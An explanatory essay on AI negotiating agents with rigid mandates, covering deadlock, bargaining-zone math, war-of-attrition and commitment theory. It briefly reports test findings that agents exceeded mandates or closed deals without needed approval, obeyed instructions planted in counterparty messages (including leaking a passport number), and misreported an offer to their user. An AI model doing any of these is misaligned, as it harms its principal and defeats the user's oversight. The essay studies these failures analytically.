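# Delegated AI negotiators with rigid mandates: how to settle or leave without costly deadlock

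## Rigid mandates and the ways a delegated negotiation fails

In a delegated negotiation, at least one side has someone or something else bargain on its behalf. The person or organisation being represented is the principal, and the representative is the agent. Home owners hire estate agents, workers send union officials, governments send diplomats, and in the past few years people and companies have begun to use software that runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The principal's instructions and limits make up the agent's mandate, which is rigid if it contains at least one limit that the agent may not relax during the negotiation ("accept nothing under $960"). Most rigid mandates are sensible on their own, but two together can rule out every deal, including deals that both principals would have welcomed. The agents may then keep refusing each other until someone intervenes.

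Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators on supplier contracts at scale and with binding terms, according to a trade-press report, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), and companies have yet to work out how much authority such software should have. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a smaller case. Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then bargained for a week without going back to their principals, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. In one deal, a seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and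 they settled on $65. Both agents had room to compromise on price, and cases where agents lack that room are more difficult.

### Values, limits and the room for a deal

A principal's reservation value is the point at which it is indifferent between a deal and no deal. This value usually comes from an alternative. For example, a seller with another offer of $900 has no reason to take $890. The bargaining zone is the set of terms that both principals prefer to no deal, and the surplus is their combined gain from a deal compared with no deal.

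*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on business-school negotiation exercises, defines the bargaining zone formally. Party *i* gets utility *u<sub>i</sub>*(ω) from an agreement ω, and *b<sub>i</sub>* from its best alternative if the talks fail. The bargaining zone is the set of agreements for which *u<sub>i</sub>*(ω) > *b<sub>i</sub>* for every party, and it may be empty. The surplus at ω is the sum of the differences *u<sub>i</sub>*(ω) − *b<sub>i</sub>* across all parties.

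Delegation adds a mandated limit, which is the worst terms the agent may accept. This limit can equal the principal's reservation value or be stricter. The *PieArena* formulas don't represent it separately, because they assign a utility of minus infinity to any forbidden outcome, as if the party itself could never accept it. That suits a party who bargains in person, but an agent may have to refuse terms that its principal would gladly take.

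Suppose a seller would accept $900 for a used machine and a buyer would pay $1,000. Any price in between leaves both better off and determines how they split the $100 surplus. The seller tells its agent not to go below $960, and the buyer tells its agent not to go above $940. Each limit reserves $60 of the surplus for the side that set it, so the two agents together demand $120 out of $100.

In general, let *s* and *b* be the reservation values of seller and buyer, and *L<sub>s</sub>* and *L<sub>b</sub>* the limits of their agents. A permitted price exists only if *L<sub>s</sub>* ≤ *L<sub>b</sub>*, which is the same as saying that the two demands fit inside the surplus:

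(*L<sub>s</sub>* − *s*) + (*b* − *L<sub>b</sub>*) ≤ *b* − *s*

Here the two $60 limits add up to $20 more than the $100 available, so bargaining skill cannot close the gap.

### Three kinds of failure

The machine example is a mandate conflict because the principals' values overlap but the limits they set for their agents do not. The principals lose a deal worth $100, although neither agent has done anything wrong.

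Now suppose the agents have the same instructions but their principals have different alternatives. The seller has another customer ready to pay $960, and the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere for $940. The agents' limits now equal their principals' reservation values, and the bargaining zone is empty. Any price would leave at least one principal worse off, and the two together would lose $20 by trading. The right result is a clean exit, which means ending the negotiation promptly and truthfully once no permitted deal is available.

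The agents could exchange the same offers and refusals in both cases, which makes it hard to design a mandate. A rule that pushes them to agree would gain $100 in the mandate conflict but lose $20 when the zone is empty. A rule that makes them leave at the first impasse would correctly end the talks when the zone is empty, but would forgo the $100 in the mandate conflict.

A deal can be impossible even when the two sides' price limits overlap. In a *PieArena* exercise about the sale of a site, the limits overlap comfortably, but the buyer insists on full freedom over how it uses the site, and the seller will sell only if the present use continues. Zhu and colleagues treat both requirements as absolute, so a competent negotiator notices the conflict early and leaves, without offering a better price to get the other side to drop its requirement.

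*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests AI agents that handle refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated principal. It likewise includes scenarios (10% of the total) where no agreement fits the final mandate and only walking away counts as success. Liu calls the floor in the mandate a "reservation value", but it is a limit the agent must obey, and the score does not depend on whether the principal would privately have settled for less. An agent can therefore get full marks for walking away in a case that would have been a mandate conflict with a human principal.

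In a behavioural failure, the agents miss a deal that their mandates allow. Suppose the seller's agent can go down to $930 and the buyer's agent up to $970. The demands are now 30 and 30, and any price from $930 to $970 is acceptable to both sides. The agents can still fail if the seller's agent stops at $985 and the buyer's at $915, each waiting for the other to move. They can also fail if the buyer has said it would like to pay about $920 and its agent announces $920 as an absolute maximum, because the seller's agent, with its floor of $930, then leaves. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call this second failure preference hardening, in which the agent presents its principal's flexible wish to the other side as a hard constraint.

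| Failure | Seller's reservation value | Seller's agent's limit | Buyer's agent's limit | Buyer's reservation value | Total gain from a deal | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate conflict | $900 | $960 | $940 | $1,000 | $100 | A deal, which the mandates forbid |
| Empty bargaining zone | $960 | $960 | $940 | $940 | −$20 | Clean exit |
| Behavioural failure | $900 | $930 | $970 | $1,000 | $100 | A deal at $930 to $970 |

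### What deadlock costs

Any of these situations can turn into a deadlock, in which neither side concedes or leaves while delay harms at least one of them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that makes deadlocks easy to count. It defines a deadlock as a dialogue between a buyer's and a seller's agent that reaches its maximum length, 30 rounds in the paper's tests, with neither an agreement nor an explicit rejection. Some of the buyer agents kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated its lowest price.

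Suppose a deal is worth $100 in total and each day of waiting costs each principal $5. Together they lose $10 a day, so after ten days the delay has cost as much as the deal was worth. If they settle after four days, they keep $60. If they give up after four days, they are $40 worse off than if they had never negotiated. When the bargaining zone is empty, no deal is possible, so even the first day of waiting is a pure loss.

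The $5 can stand for work the buyer may have waiting for the machine, or for fees to a platform, to a lawyer or for running the model. It can also reflect that, in the meantime, the seller cannot promise the machine to anyone else and the buyer has to keep $940 free. Alternatives also expire. If the seller's other offer of $900 lapses on Wednesday and the next best is $850, the delay has lowered the seller's reservation value, which weakens the seller in this negotiation and the next one. Zhu and colleagues stress the wasted computation, which is probably the smallest of these costs for a single purchase but might matter more to a company that runs thousands of negotiations at once.

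### Why principals set rigid limits

Principals can't always avoid wasteful mandate conflicts by telling each agent the true reservation value and letting it use its judgment, because sometimes the limit is not the principal's to relax. In the United States, the Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated, and an agent that buys for a federal office is bound by the same limit. Safety requirements work similarly. A hospital that forbids its agent to buy uncertified ventilators does not want it to make an exception for a very good discount.

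Distrust of the agent is another reason, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. In the consumer purchases that Zhu and colleagues simulated, buyer agents exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36% to 11.76%, depending on the model. Those models are old by now, but newer ones have not made the problem disappear. Liu tested 17 models from 2025 and 2026 that anyone can download and run. They agreed to terms worse than the principal's current limit in 1% to 26% of episodes, and in 2% to 23% they closed a deal or shared a protected document without an approval they needed. (The leading commercial models were not among the 17.)

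These agents had written limits and still made unauthorised agreements, so a limit is rigid only if something outside the model enforces it. When Liu added a check in ordinary code between one of the models and its binding actions, nearly all the unauthorised agreements disappeared. Payment systems are also moving towards external enforcement. *Agents of Commerce*, an article on an early version of Google's protocol for purchases by agents, describes a cryptographically signed "intent mandate" that sets price limits, timing and the attributes of the item. Under the later *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the mandates for the checkout and the payment can serve as evidence in a dispute.

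A hard limit also protects against persuasion. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small office shop, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes and other goods at a substantial loss. The other side may not need to be persuasive. In Liu's tests, models followed instructions planted in counterparty messages, such as to accept the offer or hand over a passport number, in 5% to 57% of the episodes where they received one. An enforced floor caps what the principal can lose on price, though it doesn't stop the model from revealing a passport number.

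Secrecy is one reason the seller in the example might set a firm limit at $960 when $900 would do. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that captured on average 70% of the gain available to its principal. When Liu added a single sentence in which the agent stated its limit, that figure fell to zero because the counterparty offered exactly that amount and refused to move. The language models disclosed their limits in 2% to 80% of episodes. A seller who expects a leak is better off if the agent knows only the $960 figure. If the agent discloses it, the seller loses the chance of a higher price but keeps the first $60 above $900. Liu's counterparty follows a script that exploits every disclosure, which is harsher than how current language models treat each other, so a leak would likely do less harm in practice.

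A larger budget may also make an agent bargain less hard. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyer agents with larger budgets won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9% between the largest and smallest average discounts. Part of that could be mechanical, because a buyer with little money can only close at a low price. But a principal who sees such results will be tempted to understate what it can pay. An agent that visibly cannot yield may also get a better price. Both principals can reason this way without knowing the other's figures, so they can arrive at 60 plus 60 even when both are reasonable.

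### Mandated fallbacks and flexible authority

Designs that try to prevent these failures fall into two families. A mandated fallback is a procedure, written into the mandate, that takes over when the agents fail to agree. It may be a timed exit, a lottery, or arbitration, in which an outsider decides. In the instructions of the seller's agent it might look like this:

> If you have not agreed on a price by 17:00 on Friday, ask the platform to toss a coin between the last two offers. Accept the result if it is $900 or more. Otherwise, end the negotiation and tell the other side that you cannot go further.

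If the buyer's agent has a matching clause with a ceiling of $1,000 and the last offers are $960 and $940, either price falls inside the bargaining zone. The seller gets $60 or $40 of the $100 surplus, and the buyer gets the rest. In the version with the empty zone, the seller's clause would have a floor of $960 and the buyer's a ceiling of $940. One agent would then decline whichever way the coin falls, and the negotiation would be over by Friday evening. A timed exit alone would also have stopped the delay, but in the mandate conflict it would have given up the $100 surplus.

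The clause has its own weaknesses. It puts the $900 figure back into the instructions, where the agent can leak it, unless the platform holds the figure and does the checking. Agents that know about the coin may also concede less before Friday or make a more extreme last offer, which is known as the chilling effect.

Flexible authority is permission for the agent to relax a limit itself, or to ask the principal to do so. A clause of the asking kind could read:

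> Do not accept less than $960 on your own. If the other side will not go that high, send me its best offer and wait for my answer.

The buyer's agent offers $940, and the seller accepts because it could get only $900 elsewhere. If the seller's alternative were worth $960, it would refuse and its agent could leave. The seller, as the principal, uses its private knowledge to decide whether to settle or leave, which the agents cannot determine between themselves, and its agent never has to know the $900 figure. But the principal must be reachable, answer before the delay gets expensive, and rely on the agent's account of how the talks stand.

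Pan and colleagues used this kind of arrangement in their experiments. The agent can consult its user privately at any turn, and no deal is final without the user's consent. But the user decides based on what the agent reports, and in one example an agent tells its user that the other side has offered $52 when the actual offer is $48.

A single mandate can also mix rigid and flexible parts. In Liu's test, the agent accepts offers above a threshold on its own, must ask first about offers in a band below it, and may never go under a floor. Once the other side's best offer is under that floor, asking does not help, and the agent still needs an instruction about when to leave.

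## Theory of standoffs between two firm negotiators

In the mandate conflict over the used machine, the seller's agent may not go below $960 and the buyer's agent may not go above $940. But neither agent can tell whether the other has a rigid mandate or is bluffing. A seller's agent that refuses $940 may have no permission to accept it, or it may have permission to go down to $900 and be waiting for the buyer's agent to give in first. Economists have a standard model of such standoffs, which gives fairly exact predictions of how long they last, what they cost, and what changes when more of the agents really cannot move.

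### From animal contests to bargaining

The model comes from biology. In 1974 John Maynard Smith analysed contests in which two animals want the same thing, say a patch of territory, and display at each other until one leaves. Both lose time and energy by waiting, but only the one that stays longer gets the territory. No fixed staying time can be stable, because if every animal left after ten minutes, one that stayed for eleven would always win. A random staying time can be stable if each animal has the same chance of leaving in every minute, and that chance is just high enough to make another minute of waiting worthwhile for its rival. On average, the two animals' combined losses from waiting equal the value of the territory.

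Economists call a standoff between two firm negotiators a war of attrition. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) lists labour strikes, firms leaving a declining industry, rival technical standards and bargaining among the model's later uses.

In bargaining, the side that gives in still gets a share. If each agent demands $60 of the $100 surplus, the one that gives in gets $40 and the other gets $60, so they are fighting over the $20 difference.

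### How fast each side gives in

The main bargaining version is by Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Start with two agents that could both give in, although neither can be sure of that about the other. Suppose a gain loses 5% of its value for each day of delay. (This differs a little from the flat $5 a day in the earlier example, since a percentage cost shrinks along with the gain.)

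Each morning, the seller's agent can accept $940, a gain of $40 for its principal, or hold out for another day. Holding out costs 5% of $40, or $2. If the buyer's agent gives in that day, the seller gains $60 instead, which is $20 more. Waiting therefore breaks even when the chance of a concession is 2/20, or 10%. If the chance were higher, the seller's agent would never give in, and if it were lower, it would give in at once. So a standoff in which either agent might still give in requires each to have exactly a 10% chance of conceding each day.

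In general, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the share that side *i* demands and *r<sub>j</sub>* the discount rate of the other side, *j*. Side *i* gives in at the rate

*λ<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*) / (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

The numerator is what side *j* loses by waiting a day, since it could have had 1 − *a<sub>i</sub>* immediately. The denominator is the disputed share, which *j* wins if *i* gives in. Side *i*'s rate depends on *j*'s impatience because the rate has to keep *j* willing to wait, and an impatient opponent waits only if it expects a quick concession.

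Either agent can end the standoff, so it ends at a combined rate of 20% a day, after 5 days on average. Each principal expects $40, because its agent could take $40 on the first morning and waiting is worth exactly as much. Together they expect $80 of the $100, so the expected loss from delay is $20, which equals the amount in dispute, as it did with the animals.

More patience does not reduce this loss. If the discount rate were 0.5% a day instead of 5%, each side would give in at a rate of 1% a day and the mean wait would be 50 days, but the two principals would still lose $20.

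The agents don't just meet at $950 because, by offering that price, the seller's agent would reveal that $960 was not its real limit. The seller's agent still wouldn't know whether the buyer's agent was rigid, so the buyer's agent could stay at $940 and wait for the seller's agent to accept. Abreu and Gul prove that when both agents can make offers very frequently, the agent that reveals its flexibility gives in completely almost immediately, whatever the order and timing of the offers. They note that this result can fail if some stubborn agents ask for 60 but would take, say, 48, because a partial concession then has a chance of success.

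### When some agents really cannot move

A war of attrition between agents that can all concede has more than one equilibrium. For instance, the buyer's agent might give in immediately because it expects the seller's agent never to concede, and the seller's agent would then have no reason to. Abreu and Gul get a single equilibrium by adding agents that cannot concede.

Let a share *z* of the agents on each side have a rigid mandate to get 60. Both sides know *z*, but neither knows which kind of agent it is facing. The seller's agents as a group must still concede at 10% a day, since the buyer's calculation has not changed. But only flexible agents concede, so the longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be rigid. At *z* = 0.1, an agent that has held out for 10 days has a 27% chance of being rigid, rising to 74% after 20 days. To maintain the overall rate, the remaining flexible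 agents must concede at a rate that rises from 11% a day at the start to 38% by day 20.

At some point there are no flexible agents left. The share of agents still holding out on day *t* is e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>, and the last flexible agent has conceded when this share has fallen to *z*. That happens on day

*T* = −ln(*z*) / 0.1

which is day 23 if *z* = 0.1 and day 7 if *z* = 0.5. Both sides must run out of flexible agents on the same day. If the sellers' side ran out first, a flexible buyer's agent would know it was facing a rigid opponent and would give in at once. Flexible sellers' agents would see this coming and hold out a little longer to benefit from it, so they wouldn't have run out after all.

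After day *T*, the only pairs still negotiating are those in which both agents are rigid, and these pairs are permanently deadlocked. The chance of such a pair is *z*<sup>2</sup>, or 1% at *z* = 0.1 and 25% at *z* = 0.5.

A rigid agent earns $60 if and when its opponent gives in. The opponent does so around day *t* with probability density 0.1e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>, and by then the $60 is worth only 60e<sup>−0.05*t*</sup>. Adding this up over all days until *T* gives

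∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> 60 · 0.1e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup> · e<sup>−0.05*t*</sup> d*t* = 40(1 − e<sup>−0.15*T*</sup>) = 40(1 − *z*<sup>1.5</sup>)

The last step uses the fact that e<sup>−0.1*T*</sup> = *z*. The result is $38.70 at *z* = 0.1 and $25.90 at *z* = 0.5.

| Share of rigid agents on each side | Last flexible agent concedes | Chance of permanent deadlock | Flexible agent expects | Rigid agent expects | Average loss out of $100 |
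|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Day 23 | 1% | $40 | $38.70 | $20.30 |
| 30% | Day 12 | 9% | $40 | $33.40 | $23.90 |
| 50% | Day 7 | 25% | $40 | $25.90 | $34.10 |
| 90% | Day 1 | 81% | $40 | $5.80 | $81.50 |

A flexible agent expects $40 whatever *z* is, because it can always accept the other side's price on the first day. If it waits until day *T* without success, it can still take its $40. A rigid agent lacks this option, so its expected payoff is lower by the option's value. When only 10% of agents are rigid, the option is worth about $1.30, because nine out of ten opponents have conceded by day *T* and 23 days of delay have reduced the value of the $40 by two thirds. When half of the agents are rigid, the option is worth about $14. Rigidity earns less as it spreads because a rigid agent depends on concessions from flexible opponents, and it meets fewer of them.

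### Unequal sides

In these balanced examples a rigid agent never does better than a flexible one, but a stronger reputation for rigidity helps the side that has it. Suppose 10% of sellers' agents are rigid but only 5% of buyers' agents. With agents giving in at 10% a day, the buyers' side would run out of flexible agents on day 30 and the sellers' side on day 23. For both sides to run out on the same day, half of the buyers' agents have to give in at the start, which leaves 10% of the rest rigid, as on the sellers' side. A flexible seller's agent now expects $50 (half the time $60, half the time $40), and a flexible buyer's agent still expects $40.

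Impatience, by contrast, weakens a side's position. Suppose again that 10% of agents on each side are rigid, but the buyer's discount rate is 10% a day. The seller's agents must now concede at 20% a day to keep the buyer's agent willing to wait, so their reputation for rigidity grows twice as fast as that of the buyer's agents. For the buyer's side to catch up, about 68% of its agents must give in at the start, which raises the seller's expected gain to almost $54.

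Asking for less can also help. If the seller's agent asks for 50 instead of 60, and a tenth of the agents that ask for 50 are also rigid, its side concedes at 25% a day and the buyer's side at 20%. The buyer's agent now lags behind, so it gives in immediately in 37% of cases. On average, the seller gets about $43.70, more than the $40 it would get by asking for 60, and the buyer gets $50.

Abreu and Gul show that if agents can choose among many possible demands, delay disappears in the limit as truly rigid agents become very rare. Side *i* then gets a share *r<sub>j</sub>*/(*r<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>j</sub>*) of the surplus, which is half each if the two are equally patient. This result is encouraging for negotiations between mostly flexible agents, but it helps little if rigid mandates are common or if everybody's mandate starts at 60.

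Quick agreement when rigid negotiators are rare also depends on both sides knowing what a deal is worth. In Pei and Vairo's *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2023), the seller's cost is private and either high or low. Delay can then persist even when almost nobody is rigid, provided that the two costs are far enough apart and the low one is likely enough. The buyer opens with a price between the two costs. A high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so it can credibly refuse, and it demands the whole surplus. A low-cost seller would like to make the same demand but is deterred by the long wait that comes with it. Some of the delay in such a market therefore serves to distinguish sellers that can't lower their price from those that could but refuse to.

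### Deadlines, alternatives and ultimatums

In the models so far, agents could wait forever. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) adds a deadline whose exact arrival is uncertain. Flexible agents still imitate rigid ones, but they now also risk missing the deadline, which explains why so many real negotiations end in a rush of last-minute deals.

A simpler case with a known closing time explains the rush. Suppose the talks about the machine end at a fixed time, and the agents trade at $950 if both give in at the last moment. Let *q* be the chance that the other agent gives in then. An agent expects to gain 40 + 10*q* dollars by giving in and 60*q* dollars by holding out. These are equal at *q* = 80%, so each side expects $48 and the agents miss the deal 4% of the time. This requires fewer than one in five agents to be rigid by then. Gaining $48 at closing time is better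 than gaining $40 today if closing is less than about 3.6 days away. So nobody gives in during those last days, and then most agents give in together at closing time.

A deadline two days away would preserve about $87 of the $100, compared with $80 without a deadline. A deadline ten days away would save nothing, because the agents would fight the usual war of attrition for the first six days and then go quiet. Fanning's *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* (2016) extends the analysis to agreements that take an unpredictable time to implement, such as the transfer of a player between sports clubs, which can collapse after the clubs agree if the paperwork arrives after midnight. An agent that still needs its principal's signature runs a similar risk.

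Good alternatives can remove the standoff. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) cites 2002 work by Compte and Jehiel in which toughness need not help once the players have outside options. Suppose the seller finds another customer at $945 and the buyer finds an equivalent machine at $955. If the buyer's agent insists on $940, a flexible seller's agent has no reason to give in, since it can get $945 elsewhere. Pretending to be stuck at $940 therefore gains the buyer nothing and may lose it the deal. Two flexible agents would do better to stop pretending and settle between $945 and $955. If one agent really is rigid, the other promptly leaves for its outside option.

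Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, model an ultimatum as a threat to seek a binding decision from a court or an arbitrator. (The work has since appeared in a journal as *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (2025).) Some players have a justified demand and never concede. They make the threat as soon as they have gathered their evidence, which takes a random amount of time. Other players have no evidence but can bluff by making the same threat. The opponent either yields or pays to have the case decided, and the court sides with a justified player against an unjustified one.

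This power often hurts the side that holds it. A justified player would sooner or later go to court, so each day without a court case is evidence that the player's demand is not justified. Holding out therefore builds the player's reputation more slowly. The effect can reverse in a middle range of reputations, where bluffers threaten so often that a player who makes no threat looks more genuine. But if justified players are very rare on both sides, the ultimatum always weakens the side that has it. In the machine sale, giving the power only to the seller's agent would make that agent accept $940 almost at once. The seller would get the $40 it could expect anyway, and the buyer's gain would rise from $40 to $60.

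The standoff can become endless when both sides have frequent access to the court. In the machine example, the threshold is the concession rate of 10% a day. If justified players on both sides get a chance to go to court more often than once every ten days on average, there may be equilibria in which neither side's reputation ever builds up and the talks never end. Ekmekci and Zhang conclude that more convenient access to a court may be counterproductive. But players in their model choose whether to go to court, so this conclusion does not directly apply to a procedure that starts automatically.

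### One reputation in many negotiations

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser consider a central player who bargains with two others at the same time. This player is either rigid in both negotiations or flexible in both, and everybody sees every concession. Here, a reputation for toughness can become a disadvantage.

Suppose a company's agent bargains with two suppliers' agents, with $100 at stake in each negotiation. Every agent demands $60, and the discount rate is 5% a day. The company's agent has a 15% chance of being rigid, the strong supplier's has a 40% chance, and the weak supplier's has a 10% chance. If the two negotiations were separate, the company would expect $40 from the one with the strong supplier. It would expect $46.70 from the other, because the weak supplier's agent would give in at the start a third of the time, for a total of $86.70 across both.

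Now suppose each supplier can see the other negotiation. If the company's agent concedes to one supplier, it reveals that it is flexible and then has to concede to the other. Conceding now brings $40 from each side, or $80, so another day of waiting costs 5% of $80, or $4. The strong supplier's agent can wait without conceding, so the company's only possible gain from waiting is the $20 it wins if the weak supplier's agent concedes. To keep the company's agent waiting, the weak supplier's agent has to concede at a rate of 4/20, or 20% a day, which is twice the normal rate.

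This makes the weak supplier's reputation grow quickly, and it catches up with the strong supplier's 40% after about 7 days. The company must reach 40% at the same time, but its reputation grows at only 10% a day, so it would have to start from 20% instead of its actual 15%. To close the gap, the company's agent gives in to both suppliers at the start a quarter of the time. The company's expected total falls from $86.70 to $80, and the strong supplier's gain falls from $52.50 to about $47.90. The weak supplier's gain rises from $40 to $45.

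The effect arises only when one of the outside players has the strongest reputation of the three. Even then, the central player's total stays the same if its reputation is the weakest. When the central player does lose, the loss doesn't vanish as rigid players become rare, as long as the ratios between the three reputations stay fixed. If each outside player sees only that the other negotiation has ended, and not who gave in, the central player loses even when all three start with the same reputation. A settlement then makes the central player seem less likely to be rigid, since a rigid player might never have reached one.

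### What people do in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in laboratory experiments. Participants first announced their demands, and if these were incompatible, either side could concede in a second stage. The experimenters introduced players that stuck to a fixed demand, which gave everyone else a reason to copy them.

Many participants copied the stubborn type, as the theory predicts. Others opened with a demand that gave the stubborn type what it wanted. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and took longer to agree, than the model predicts. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser take this as a sign that there was more stubbornness among participants than the experimenters had introduced. They also point to records from eBay's Best Offer system, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement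 and many fail, some after a considerable delay. The model therefore seems to predict the direction of people's behaviour correctly, but it probably understates how much they lose.

### How well the model fits software agents

Some of the assumptions suit software better than people. Abreu and Gul's results stop depending on the bargaining procedure when offers are frequent, and software agents can exchange offers within seconds. An agent whose limit is enforced by outside code is also rigid in exactly the model's sense. Liu found that agents with only written limits sometimes break them, so the share of agents that truly cannot give in is smaller than the share with rigid mandates. Preference hardening has the opposite effect because it makes a flexible agent look rigid, even if nobody intended that.

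The basic model does not account for copied agents. A vendor may sell the same agent to thousands of principals, and other counterparties can then learn something about every copy from one copy's concession. This resembles the single reputation in *Reputational Spillovers*, except that the loss falls on principals who have never heard of each other. If both sides use the same product, their agents may also tend to be rigid in the same cases. With independent agents and *z* = 0.1, only 1% of pairs deadlock permanently. If the two agents were always either both rigid or both flexible, 10% would.

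The discount rate that matters is the principal's, even though software can wait at almost no cost. If cheap software does make both principals more patient, the standoff lasts longer but the expected loss stays at $20. If it makes only one of them more patient, that side gains at the other's expense. The model also excludes flat daily costs. Without them, two rigid agents lose only the $100 deal. With them, the principals would keep losing money after day 23, when neither has any hope of a concession.

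Making the agents' instructions inspectable would change the most, because the standoff depends on neither side knowing whether the other can move. If a platform could certify each agent's mandate, a flexible agent facing a rigid one would accept the $40 immediately, two rigid agents with incompatible limits would leave immediately, and two flexible agents would gain nothing by pretending to be rigid. Certification would also reward a principal for being the only one with a rigid agent. An agent's own description of its mandate is no substitute for certification, since a bluffing agent would also claim to be rigid.

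The model's assumptions about knowledge and calculation fit AI negotiators worst. Its agents know the discount rates, the share of rigid opponents and the size of the surplus, and they give in at random at exactly the right rate. Training a language model does not obviously produce a 10% daily chance of concession. An agent that doesn't know whether the bargaining zone is empty also cannot work out *T*, because there may be no $40 to gain by conceding.

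## Theory of why principals tie their agents' hands

In the war of attrition between evenly matched sides, rigid agents earned less than flexible ones, but neither agent could see whether the other was able to concede. A limit works very differently when the other side can see it.

### Winning by being unable to yield

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing a maximum of $16,000 achieves little, because any buyer would say the same. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

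An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. In Schelling's example, a board of directors has authorised its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling had spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where, he recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he continually saw the idea at work.

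The tactic works only if the seller knows about the limit, believes it will hold, and is still free to accept it. If the seller doesn't know about the limit, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. A bet is a weaker commitment than it looks, because the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer. A limit based on a principle or a round figure is easier to believe than one set at an odd amount. Schelling found it hard to imagine a firm commitment to exactly $2.07½. If the seller is already bound to $19,000, there is no sale. Two parties who bargain by letter can deadlock this way by accident, when each signs a binding demand before the other's letter arrives.

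Narrow instructions can also protect a principal from threats about other issues. Schelling describes a tariff negotiator whose instructions cover only cheese and automobiles. A threat to raise some other tariff is useless against this negotiator, who has no authority to discuss it. Similarly, an AI agent authorized to negotiate over only one machine would be hard to pressure with threats about next year's service contract.

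### The choice of a mandate as a game

Both principals can reason like Schelling's buyer. Suppose each chooses between a flexible mandate and a rigid one that demands $60 of the $100 surplus in the machine sale. They choose at the same time, and their agents can read each other's mandates when they meet, so nobody bluffs or waits. Two flexible agents split the surplus equally, a flexible agent gives a rigid one $60, and two rigid agents leave without a deal.

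| Gains (seller, buyer) | Buyer's agent flexible | Buyer's agent rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent flexible | $50, $50 | $40, $60 |
| Seller's agent rigid | $60, $40 | $0, $0 |

A principal facing a flexible agent earns $60 with a rigid agent and $50 with a flexible one. If the other side's agent is rigid, the principal earns $40 with a flexible agent and nothing with a rigid one. The game therefore has two equilibria with one rigid and one flexible agent, and neither wastes any of the surplus. But the principals need some way to know which of them will send the rigid agent, and strangers who choose simultaneously don't have one.

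There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each principal chooses rigidity with some probability *p*. A rigid mandate then earns 60(1 − *p*) on average, and a flexible one earns 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*). Principals are willing to choose either if the two are equal:

60 − 60*p* = 50 − 10*p*, so *p* = 0.2

Both agents are rigid in 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 4% of pairs, and each side expects 60 × 0.8 = $48. If all principals stayed flexible, each would get $50, but any one of them could get $60 by switching to a rigid mandate.

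A loss of 4% is small, but it grows quickly as the rigid demand increases. For a demand of *d* dollars, the same calculation gives *p* = (*d* − 50)/50, and each side expects *d*(100 − *d*)/50 dollars.

| Rigid demand | Principals who choose it | Pairs that deadlock | Each side expects | Flexible agent's expectation if mandates are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48 | $40 |
| $70 | 40% | 16% | $42 | $30 |
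| $80 | 60% | 36% | $32 | $20 |
| $90 | 80% | 64% | $18 | $10 |

A principal who sets a greedier mandate gets more from flexible agents, but leaves those agents so little that their own principals have less to lose by being rigid too. The last column gives the result of a war of attrition in which both sides make the same demand and neither can see the other's mandate. If principals are going to make these demands anyway, they do better when the agents can see who is able to concede.

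### When an attempt to commit may fail

A mandate may turn out less firm than the principal intended, for example because the AI model does not follow it. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) was the first paper to formalize Schelling's idea, and it included this uncertainty. In it, both sides announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns privately how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer.

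Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyses a simple version in which each side is effectively unable to back down with probability *q*, and can otherwise do so without penalty. For any *q*, there is an equilibrium in which the two sides deadlock with probability *q*<sup>2</sup>. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock.

To see why modest demands are unstable, suppose *q* = 20% and both sides plan to demand $50, but the seller considers demanding $60 instead. If the seller is stuck, it gets $60 unless the buyer is stuck too, for an average of $48. If the seller can back down, it gets the $50 that the buyer offered. When the buyer backs down as well, they also split the unclaimed $10 equally, which raises the seller's average to $54. The seller therefore expects 0.2 × 48 + 0.8 × 54 = $52.80, which is better than $50. The buyer can make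 the same calculation, so they can end up in deadlock even if neither is irrational or misinformed.

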